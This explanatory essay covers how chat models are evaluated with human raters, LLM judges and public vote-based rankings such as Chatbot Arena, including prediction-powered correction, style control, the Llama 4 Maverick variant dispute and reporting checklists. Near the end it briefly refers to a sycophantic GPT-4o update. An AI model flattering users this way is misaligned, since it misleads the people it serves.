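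High agreement among human raters didn't guarantee a good LLM judge. On a dataset about loneliness, the human raters' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.90, and swapping in the best judge's ratings lowered it to 0.61. On DICES, the safety dataset, alpha was only 0.20, and ten of the eleven judges lowered it further. On MultiPref, where people compare chat responses, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

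### Items that divide people

In the dataset that Subasic and colleagues built, called UPHELD, five people rated each reply. They judged how closely its content and style matched a professional writer's reply, and whether it was a reasonable way to continue the conversation. All five gave the same rating for about a quarter of the items. The more the raters agreed, the more often an LLM judge matched their most common rating:

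| Human ratings | Judge using a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five agree | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four agree | 38% | 80% |
| All five agree | 63% | 93% |

The two columns aren't comparable, because a guess is more likely to be right with two possible answers than with five. A team that tested its yes/no judge only on unanimous items would report 93%, then use the judge on traffic where most items divide people. Unanimous items are still the best place to look for the judge's faults, because a mismatch there is hard to attribute to taste.

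UPHELD also reports that the yes/no judge's correlation with content ratings fell from 0.40 to 0.23 when it had to explain its answer. The request for an explanation may not have caused the drop, because the question changed too. One version of the instructions asked whether the two replies contained the same information, and the other asked whether the reply seemed natural and human.

People also disagree a lot about long research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked reports that six systems wrote to answer computer science questions. Two experts ranked the same three reports for each question, which produced 600 pairs. The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of the pairs, and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with them on 51.6%. Agreement was similar for judges from three companies, ranging from 51.5% to 57.1%.

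The experts agree with each other too little to provide a demanding test, so a gap of about three points is weak evidence that the judge is nearly as good as an expert. Part of their disagreement comes from cases where one expert calls a tie and another picks a winner, which count as full disagreements. The researchers write that half credit for these cases would raise agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement (45% of cases) would raise it only to 77.5%.

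The judge's rankings matched the experts' more closely for systems than for individual reports, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.25 (1 means identical order). Leaving out one system, Elicit, raised the correlation for systems to 0.70. With so few systems, neither of the correlations for systems is very reliable.

The study's results on separate criteria are more useful. The judge scored how much of the expected content each report covered. In a smaller set of 60 pairs, those scores matched the experts' overall preferences only 25% of the time, but matched their ratings of coverage 58% of the time. Overall preferences also reflected other qualities, so they were a poor test of the coverage score. To validate a judge's score for a criterion such as factual accuracy, a team has to compare it with human ratings of that same criterion.

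Hwang and colleagues also conclude that the judge agrees more with experts working near their specialty than with experts deep inside it. Its agreement with overall preferences was 65% for the first group (60 pairs) and 57% for the second (75 pairs). These samples are small and the questions differed, so the gap could be due to chance. The researchers have stronger evidence that the judge's agreement with experts, like agreement between people, rises when the systems clearly differ in quality. A judge that does well when one system is clearly better may therefore do badly when the two are close.

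### Raters and users

Even a judge that agrees with raters may not predict what users respond to. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from the question sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They tested whether four LLM judges could pick the answer with the most votes from four answers to the same question. The judges were right 8% to 16% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Models that tried to write popular answers added more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning, while the answers users voted for stood out more for their emotion and expression.

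Votes are a doubtful measure of quality, since a joke or an early answer can get many of them. People's choices also depend on the setting. When 100 raters compared AI answers with real ones side by side, they preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of 134 pairs, although they nearly always thought the real one looked more human. A judge with the same preferences could agree well with raters and still fail to predict votes. If the team cares about what users do after reading a response, such as whether they have to ask again, it should also check the judge against that behavior.

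A program that the researchers fitted to the votes did much better than the judges. A DeepSeek model scored each answer's logic, emotion and expression, and the program learned from the human votes how much weight to give each score. The program picked the top answer 43.5% of the time, compared with 14.1% for a DeepSeek judge that ranked the answers directly.

### Prediction-powered inference

If a judge's error is measurable, the team can correct for it. The method is called prediction-powered inference:

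corrected win rate = judge's win rate on the large set + (people's win rate on the sample - judge's win rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge gives B a win rate of 60% on the 5,000 prompts. On the other 300, it gives B 61% and people give B 54%. The corrected win rate is 60% + (54% - 61%), or 53%.

How precise this is depends mainly on how often the judge and people make different choices:

standard error = sqrt(J(1 - J) / N + (D - g²) / n)

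J is the judge's win rate on the N prompts in the large set. D is the share of the n sampled prompts on which the judge and people differ, and g is the gap between their win rates on the sample. If the judge and people differ on 25% of the sample, the standard error is sqrt(0.24 / 5,000 + (0.25 - 0.0049) / 300), or 2.9 points. The 300 human ratings alone also have a standard error of 2.9 points, so adding the judge's 5,000 comparisons does not make the estimate more precise. If they differ on only 10%, the standard error is 1.9 points, which would take about 680 ratings to reach with human ratings alone.

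The correction can change the decision. The judge's own result of 60% has a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 61%, which would satisfy the team's rule that the whole interval must be above 50%. With 25% disagreement, the corrected interval runs from 47% to 59%, so the team should keep A or collect more human ratings.

A mediocre judge can still improve the team's estimate if the team gives it less weight. The team starts with the 54% win rate from people's ratings and adds half the difference between the judge's two win rates, which gives 54% + 0.5 × (60% - 61%), or 53.5%. If the judge disagrees with people 25% of the time, this lowers the standard error from 2.9 to 2.5 points. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's choices follow people's.

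On questions of taste, a judge may be unable to match a human rater on 90% of prompts. If two raters agree 70% of the time, even a judge that always picked the more popular response would differ from a single rater on at least 18% of prompts. The correction works better for questions of fact, where people should agree more. Collecting several ratings per prompt also helps, because their average varies less than a single rating.

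The sampled prompts must have the same mix as the large set, or the team must reweight them. The formula also doesn't account for lasting differences between raters, so it overstates the precision of results from a sample rated by five people. The correction moves the result toward what raters would have chosen, even where they would have been mistaken.

### Whether judges can replace people

LLM judges can match ordinary raters when the criteria are explicit. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had language models highlight and label faulty passages in text. A manual check found 49.5% of the models' marks completely correct, or 56.5% for reasoning models, similar to the result for crowd workers who had passed a qualification task. The rest were at least partly wrong, though newer models may do better.

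Some LLM judges may be more consistent than an additional human rater. In 49 of the 71 cases where a judge passed *AltRA-Test*, agreement rose when the judge's rating replaced a person's. A judge that passes is probably a better choice than one more hurried crowd worker. Experts can also put their knowledge into the criteria and have a model check responses against them, as in HealthBench.

*Judging the Judges* (2025) reports that even the best judges differed from people in a fairly simple setup. A judge can also pass a test against human raters and still be wrong. If raters overlook factual errors in confident responses, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did, a judge with the same weakness will agree with them more often than one that checks the facts. *AltRA-Test* acknowledges that shared bias limits every test based on human ratings, so a specialist still has to check the facts.

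A judge can also pass if it agrees with the largest group of raters but not with a smaller one, so the team should run the test separately for each group whose views matter to the decision.

### Which items to send to people

The team can let the judge compare frequent new versions of B during development, and send these items to people:

- **Before each release:** a new random sample, large enough to correct the judge's win rate. If the corrected interval still includes 50%, people rate more prompts.
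- **Criteria the judge has failed:** every item the decision depends on, since the judge's scores on these criteria aren't usable.
- **New types of prompts:** a random sample of about 100, before anyone relies on the judge for them.
- **Unstable choices:** pairs on which the judge changes its choice when the responses swap positions, or on which two different judges disagree.
- **Possible serious harm:** any response that the judge or a rater flags, plus a random sample of unflagged responses on the same topics. Both go to a specialist.

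Only the random samples should go into the correction. If people overturn the judge on 40% of its unstable choices, we can't assume the same rate for its consistent choices, which it may get wrong far less often.

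## Reading rankings built from public votes

A team can also use votes other people have already cast. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. It began in 2023 as a PhD research project at UC Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now a company called Arena.

### From votes to ratings

On Arena, a visitor types any prompt and gets responses from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better response, and then the site reveals the models' names (Arena, *How It Works*). The same two models answer any follow-up messages until the visitor votes, and then the site draws a new pair (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). Only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking (Arena, *FAQ*).

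In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, including votes on images, video and code. Its text ranking used about 7.9 million votes on 394 models in August, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr News (*رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, 2026).

Arena publishes its current rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. It ranks only models that are generally available to the public or that their developer has promised to release within two weeks, and it collects at least 1,000 votes before listing a model. Developers can test unreleased models under code names and get the results privately. If a developer then releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

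Arena fits ratings to all the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, so it can compare two models that never met, through opponents they have in common. It uses the same kind of scale as chess ratings:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(-gap / 400))

The gap is B's rating minus A's.

| Rating gap | Win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 25 points | 54% |
| 50 points | 57% |
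| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |

Score gaps between the top models are small. In the last week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1527 points and Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1501, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site ITHome. With a 26-point lead, the top model would win about 54% of comparisons with the tenth.

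Arena also publishes each model's rank spread, the best and worst ranks consistent with all the models' confidence intervals. Gemini 4 Carbon's interval ran from 1517 to 1537 and overlapped those of the next three models, so the model could have ranked anywhere from first to fourth. The model in eighth place could have ranked as high as third.

### What public voting gains and gives up

Visitors write new prompts every day, so a developer can't train on the exact prompts in advance. Thousands of people vote, which keeps a few raters' tastes from dominating. Many visitors also want the answer to their question and know what they meant by it, while InstructGPT's raters often had to guess what a prompt's writer meant.

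In exchange, Arena gives up most of the control that the team choosing between models A and B has over its own evaluation. Visitors have no guideline, so one may vote for the more accurate response and another for the funnier one. They also get no fact note. Arena describes its voters as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but they choose to take part, so they aren't a sample of any defined population.

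Surge AI, which sells human ratings to AI developers, gives examples of false answers that won votes. One winning response claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, but the rectangular pan has nearly twice the area. Surge also re-judged 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. I wouldn't put much weight on that figure, partly because Surge competes with Arena for customers. Two people choosing at random between two responses would also disagree about half the time, and random votes couldn't produce rating gaps of 100 points. The examples still show that a winning response can be false. Mehr News reports that Arena added a separate factuality measure in 2026, which checks claims in the responses.

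The mix of prompts can also change even when the models don't. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and it began counting those votes in May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that these prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. Voters in these chats favored the response on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier replies came from a model by the same company. Arena now corrects for both biases.

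### Style control

Voters tend to favor long, well-formatted responses, so a model can gain points by writing more. In August 2024, the group that then ran the site introduced a correction called style control, which it described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry regression:

log odds that the left response wins = left model's strength - right model's strength + length effect × length difference + formatting effects

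The formatting terms cover headers, bold text and lists. Each difference is divided by the total for both responses, because 20 extra words matter more in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word one. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together. The adjusted ratings estimate how the models would compare if their responses had the same length and formatting.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. For two equally strong models, a normalized length difference of one unit raises the longer response's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The coefficient for lists was 0.031, but it was 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the regression, presumably because responses with more lists are also longer.

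Some models moved a lot:

| Model | Overall rank before and after | Rank on hard prompts before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its own table shows little change in rank.

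The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. If longer responses usually contain more of what the user needs, the regression attributes part of that benefit to length and lowers the ratings of the models that provide it. LMSYS acknowledges this, giving the example of written-out reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Analysts can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality with this data because nobody randomly assigned the lengths.

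The regression also applies one average style effect to very different prompts. Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently in its search ranking, so it returned to unadjusted ratings there while it studied the difference. Where adjusted and unadjusted rankings both exist, it helps to compare them. If a model is far ahead in one and behind in the other, its lead depends on how much the reader values the extra text.

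### Llama 4 Maverick

A public ranking is useful only if the ranked model is the one people can use. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the ranking as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a variant customized to appeal to human voters. This variant differed from the model Meta released for download.

In a statement quoted on the blog of the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons, added the downloadable model to the site and promised to change its rules. Surge describes one of the variant's responses as a pile of bullet points, bold text and emojis that avoided a simple question.

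Under Arena's current rules, a developer that wants a model ranked before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one model. The researchers analyzed 2 million comparisons of 243 models and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had privately tested ten. A developer could publish only the score of the variant it released.

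Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had models on the site. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers, so both sides had an interest in the dispute.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many equally good variants inflates the score, just as choosing the best of 20 versions of a judge's instructions did. The top variant is usually one that happened to get favorable voters and questions. Singh and colleagues showed the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

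Those ratings had margins of error of roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With that much error, the highest-scoring of two equally good variants is overrated by about 6 points on average, the highest of ten by about 17 and the highest of 27 by about 22. In the ranking of November 2026, 22 points would be most of the gap between tenth place and first.

Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, so they didn't show a real difference. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the higher score is taking advantage of this chance variation.

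Arena objected more strongly to the claimed size of the effect. The paper's simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores for the variants, and the paper reports the result inconsistently. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible because more votes leave less room for luck.

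Arena also pointed out that new votes shrink the bias. If the best of 27 variants scores 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and then gets 3,000 new ones, its combined score is about 5 or 6 points too high. Discarding the old votes would remove the bias.

New votes don't remove the advantage when the variants really differ. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Arena approves of developers finding their best model this way, though the variant its voters like best may not be the most accurate. Willison was disappointed that Arena's reply didn't address the unpublished scores, which would help people judge how well each developer is doing. Arena's rules still allow private tests of several variants and don't require anyone to publish the results.

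Singh and colleagues' other main complaint was that data from the site was shared unevenly. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this doesn't show the model would gain as much with human voters, because Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and a fixed set of 500 prompts. The result is still good evidence that a developer can train for this kind of prompt.

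The two sides also gave different figures for the share of comparisons that involved open models, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9%. The paper puts fully open-source models at 8.9% and open-weight models at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

Arena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Even if every developer knew this, a large company can afford to build and test more variants than a university group can.

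### Vote manipulation

Anyone can vote on Arena, so someone could try to rig the ranking. Two studies tested this on simulated copies of the site. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defenses. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new ones could do so. Votes on other models can also raise a model's rank, because all the ratings are connected.

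A little cheating matters more when the top models are close. If a model would otherwise win half its comparisons, fixing 5% of its votes in its favor raises its win rate to 52.5%, which is worth about 17 Elo points.

The first study's researchers worked with Arena's developers on defenses. The site already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and detection of malicious users, and the developers were adding logins and more bot tests. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. The second study found that the defenses it tested needed strengthening. Neither study shows that anyone has manipulated the real ranking, or how well the current defenses would stop a patient attacker.

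### Recruited panels

Other rankings use recruited raters instead of anonymous visitors. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking run by Prolific. Prolific makes its money by recruiting people for studies, so it has an interest in showing that paid raters with known characteristics are worth using.

HUMAINE recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, in groups balanced by age, ethnicity and politics, and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages, which went to two anonymous models at once. An LLM judge checked for low-effort messages, and people who got three warnings had to leave. Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie on four criteria and overall. The researchers weighted the results to match census data.

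Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall among 28 models, but rankings varied with age. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Some of these differences are noise, because many lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But noise affects all three comparisons, so it probably doesn't explain why the differences were largest for age.

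Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of comparisons on the overall winner. They chose their own topics, and a chat about holiday plans may give them little reason to trust one model more than the other. To compare models on safety, a team needs prompts that test safety.

Recruitment makes the voters easier to describe, but it doesn't make them typical users. Prolific participants talk to the models because they are paid to, and they may differ from other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics in ways that weighting can't correct.

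Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, runs and pays for a ranking called *SEAL Showdown*. In March 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.2 shared first place with Gemini 3 Flash, while GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort was eleventh. A team that looks up "GPT-5.2" therefore has to check which version and setting it will use.

Both Arena and Scale AI keep part of their process private, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses them as examples of the risks of private evaluation. Outsiders can check more of HUMAINE, because Prolific has released the dataset. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a later version of that dataset with 174,000 votes, and also found that groups of voters in Arena's data often prefer different models.

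### Using a ranking to choose between A and B

If the team were choosing among outside models, it could use a ranking to make a shortlist. It could drop a model that is 150 points behind and no cheaper, then test the remaining few on its own prompts. The order of models within 20 points of each other shouldn't affect the shortlist. A ranking for the team's language or type of task is more useful than the overall one.

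Model B is the company's own, so it isn't on any ranking yet. The team could ask Arena to test A and B under code names. If each got 1,000 votes, the difference between their ratings would have a margin of error of about 30 points. The team would switch for a win rate of 55%, which is a gap of 35 points, but the test would detect a true gap of that size only about 60% of the time.

More votes would fix that, but the prompts would still come from Arena's visitors. Suppose B wins 70% of comparisons on writing and 40% on coding, as before. If half the prompts on Arena were about coding, B would win 55% there but 64% on the company's own traffic, where coding is a fifth of the prompts. The company also couldn't tell from the votes whether B completes requests as often as A or makes more mistakes, and B has to pass both tests.

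The conversations may be more useful to the team than the rating. Arena shares them with the developer of an unreleased model, so the team could read a few hundred to look for faults that did not show up with its own prompts. If the team then trains B on those conversations, a higher Arena rating would be weak evidence that B had improved for the company's users.

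## Reporting a human evaluation so that others can judge it

Suppose the team announces that "human raters preferred model B 60% of the time". The sentence leaves out where the prompts came from, what the raters had to judge, how the team counted ties and whether the raters had helped to build B. Readers need these details to judge whether the 60% is reliable or meaningless.

### What most papers leave out

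Published research often has the same gaps. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from the 2024 and 2025 computational linguistics conferences in which people had judged long free-form text. They checked each paper for 20 details and gave credit for any mention, however brief. The median paper reported 7, and only five papers reported more than 13. Not every detail applies to every study, but they would expect most studies to report 15 or 16.

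| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guideline | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Where the raters came from, such as Prolific | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | just under 10% |
| Filtering of bad ratings | 6% |
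| Power analysis | 0% |

Among papers that reported these numbers, the median was three raters and 170 items. If three raters had each judged the same 170 prompts in the team's comparison of A and B, the standard error would have been about 6.5 points. A 60% win rate would then have an interval of 47% to 73%, but in nine papers out of ten the reader would see the 60% without the interval.

Researchers may have taken a step that their paper doesn't mention. Mei and colleagues call quality control rare on the grounds that only 22% of papers describe any, but some of the other studies may have trained their raters without reporting it. Readers still can't rely on quality control that a paper leaves out, even if it was done.

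The survey's reliability is modest. Three of its five raters took a test on five papers, and their answers to yes/no questions matched those of the two lead researchers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Mei and colleagues give different figures for the same agreement, 73% and a kappa of 0.54, in a sample paragraph meant to show how briefly a study can report its methods. The errors probably affect some rows of the table more than others. If raters had got 19% of the answers wrong on every question, no detail could have had a rate of 6% or 0%, so the very low rates are fairly reliable. The figure for guidelines is less certain, because a language model that answered the same questions matched the human answers on guidelines for only 50% of papers, compared with 94% on statistical measures.

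The share of papers on long-form generation that use human evaluation has also fallen. Based on the survey's counts, it was 61% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers using it still rose, from 446 to 872, but the field grew faster. These shares are approximate, because language models sorted the papers, and about a fifth of the ones that Mei and colleagues then read didn't belong. The survey also reports that researchers increasingly use people to check LLM judges, but this trend is less clear than the researchers suggest. At EMNLP, one of the largest of these conferences, the share of papers in which people and an LLM judge scored the same qualities rose from 4% to 30% and then fell to 12%.

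All of this describes computational linguistics conferences. Medical journals and companies' model reports have different habits, which the survey didn't examine.

### Attempts to repeat earlier evaluations

A report is good enough in practice if someone else can use it to run the evaluation again. ReproHum, a project involving more than 20 research groups, set out to rerun published studies and find out what makes results repeatable. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how that plan failed.

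The project started with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and dropped those that had no new human evaluation, would cost over $2,000 to repeat, or needed specialists such as doctors. It emailed the researchers behind the remaining 116 papers. For 71 papers, nobody replied. For another 16, the researchers couldn't send the texts or the rating page, most often because they had left a student position and nobody had kept the files. Some company researchers cited business reasons. After several rounds of questions, the project had the basic details of 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116.

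The team picked six of these experiments to repeat and found flaws in five that made a repeat questionable. ReproHum then changed its method. It now corrects and standardizes an experiment, runs it twice, and compares the two new results with each other instead of with the original. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, a later paper by Thomson, Reiter and Belz, reports flaws in every experiment they had selected. In some, the program had loaded the wrong system's texts. In others, researchers had excluded participants without a rule or published wrong numbers.

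Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, estimate that outsiders could repeat about 5% of human evaluations from public information, and about 20% with the original authors' help. They checked the lower figure on 20 randomly chosen papers and found the necessary material for one.

They also collected the results of six reproductions, some by members of their own team. Five compared rankings of systems, and none found the same ranking on every criterion. Of 13 rankings, three matched the original exactly and three were exactly reversed. Results were most reproducible for simple tasks. The spread between the two studies' scores was 6% of their average when people only had to say which side of an argument a text took, but 72% when they had to say how strongly they preferred one text.

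These results are worrying, but requiring identical rankings is a strict test, because two systems of nearly equal quality will often swap places by chance. Two teams tried to reproduce the same original study, which had just three raters. One of those teams used a 10-point scale instead of a 5-point one, so its study wasn't a true repeat. The original conclusions were fragile, but not necessarily wrong. The systems are also old, and six reproductions are too few to estimate a failure rate for evaluations of chat models.

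### A reporting list

*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) provides a standard form for all this, the Human Evaluation Datasheet. It has 62 questions, 21 of which repeat for each criterion, so the four judgments in the team's guideline (completeness, mistakes, manner and which response leaves less to do) would require 125 answers. Belz and Thomson admit the form is a burden, especially the first time. They recommend filling it in before collecting any ratings and publishing it as a record of the plan.

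The form makes vague answers easy to spot. It asks for the exact question raters saw, since two studies can both measure "fluency" but define it differently. It also asks whether any of the researchers were raters. In Mei and colleagues' survey, authors served as raters in 13% of the papers that described their raters.

But the form covers every kind of text-generating program, and it has no questions about a chat model's version or settings, or about whether responses appeared in random order. The list below adds these. It begins with the details that matter most, because later analysis can't correct flaws in them. For example, if the prompts favored B, even a perfectly calculated confidence interval wouldn't remove that bias.

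| What to report | The doubt it removes |
|---|---|
| 1. Each model's version and settings, and how the team chose the response to show | Users may get a different model, or an engineer may have picked B's best response |
| 2. Where the prompts came from, how the team selected them, and their number, types and languages | The set may favor one model or look nothing like real traffic |
| 3. The exact questions and the guideline | "Better" may mean friendlier when the reader assumes it means more accurate |
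| 4. Wins, losses and ties, the tie rule, and an interval that allows for both prompts and raters | The lead may be chance |
| 5. The number of raters, who they were, how they joined and what training they had | They may work for the developer, or lack the knowledge to judge |
| 6. Whether raters could tell the models apart, and the order of responses | Raters may have voted for a name or a position |
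| 7. The plan and decision rule, with every criterion measured | The team may have published only what B won |
| 8. Excluded ratings, the reason for each exclusion, and the result with them included | The team may have removed inconvenient votes |
| 9. Raw agreement, and how often raters used each answer | Raters may have read the guideline in different ways |
| 10. The individual votes and the analysis code | The program may have loaded the wrong responses, or someone may have copied a number wrongly |
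| 11. Pay, consent and the handling of personal data | The result may rest on mistreated raters or exposed users |

A short report can cover the first five items in a paragraph and put the rest in an appendix. Only item 10 would let a reader find most of the errors that Thomson and colleagues describe, because a faulty program can still produce a tidy report.

### Applying the list to GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work, covers most of this list, including who the experts were, what they compared and how often they agreed. Its main result is that the best model "matched or beat" a human professional in 47.6% of comparisons, which shows that ties count fully in the model's favor. If ties made up 10 of those percentage points, the model's win rate would be 42.6% under the half-win rule that the team uses for A and B.

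Because the report gives the numbers of tasks, responses and experts, a reader can also estimate how precise the 47.6% is. The standard error would be 1.1 points if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, and 3.4 points if the nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks always gave the same result. The actual standard error should lie between these values, plus whatever any consistent differences between experts add.

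Readers know about some of GDPval's weaknesses, such as the em dashes that could let graders identify a model, only because the researchers disclosed them. A less open report might have said only that the comparison was blind. The result is also easier to trust because the winner was Claude, a competitor's model that OpenAI had no obvious reason to favor.

OpenAI released the 220 tasks behind Claude's 47.6%, so outsiders can inspect them, but it kept the rest of its collection private. Keeping tasks private makes sense because later models may have trained on the public ones. A high score on the 220 therefore means less now than Claude's did.

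When prompts come from real users, privacy is an even stronger reason to withhold them. Removing names isn't always enough, because a tenant's account of a dispute with a landlord may identify both of them. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold detailed guidelines, which can reveal what they are trying to improve. Hidden check items are also a reason to withhold material, because they stop working once raters can read about them.

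None of these reasons justifies leaving out the number of raters, the tie rule or the confidence interval. Without figures from the A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, readers can't tell whether the new model's lead was large or tiny, and publishing the totals wouldn't have exposed anyone's conversation. As for the prompts, a developer can publish the mix of topics and a few invented examples, and let an outside auditor read the real ones. Once it stops using test prompts that users didn't write, it can release those too.

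### A model paragraph

The team could report its original comparison of A and B like this. All the numbers are invented.

> We compared models A and B with the settings our users have, and showed raters each model's first response. We drew 200 English prompts at random from our June logs, which are newer than B's training data: 160 for writing and 40 for coding, in line with our traffic. Twelve trained users of the assistant, none of them employees, judged 50 pairs each, so every pair had three raters. The responses appeared in random order without the models' names. Raters chose the response that would leave the user with less to do. They picked B 330 times and A 210 times, and called 60 pairs equal. With ties as half-wins, B's win rate is 60% (95% interval 52% to 68%, resampling prompts and raters), with 65% on writing and 40% on coding. Two raters judging the same pair gave the same answer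 70% of the time. B did everything the prompt asked in 90.5% of its responses and A in 88.5%, a difference of 2 points (-2 to 6). B relied on a factual mistake in 13% and A in 5%, a difference of 8 points (3 to 13). A specialist settled disputed answers to both questions. Before the first vote, we had decided to switch to B only if the whole interval for the difference in mistakes stayed within 5 points, so we are keeping A. We replaced one rater who failed three of ten check questions; with that rater's votes, B's win rate would be 59%. We paid all raters $20 an hour, including the one we replaced. The guideline, the votes without raters' names, and our code are public. The prompts are private because our users wrote them.
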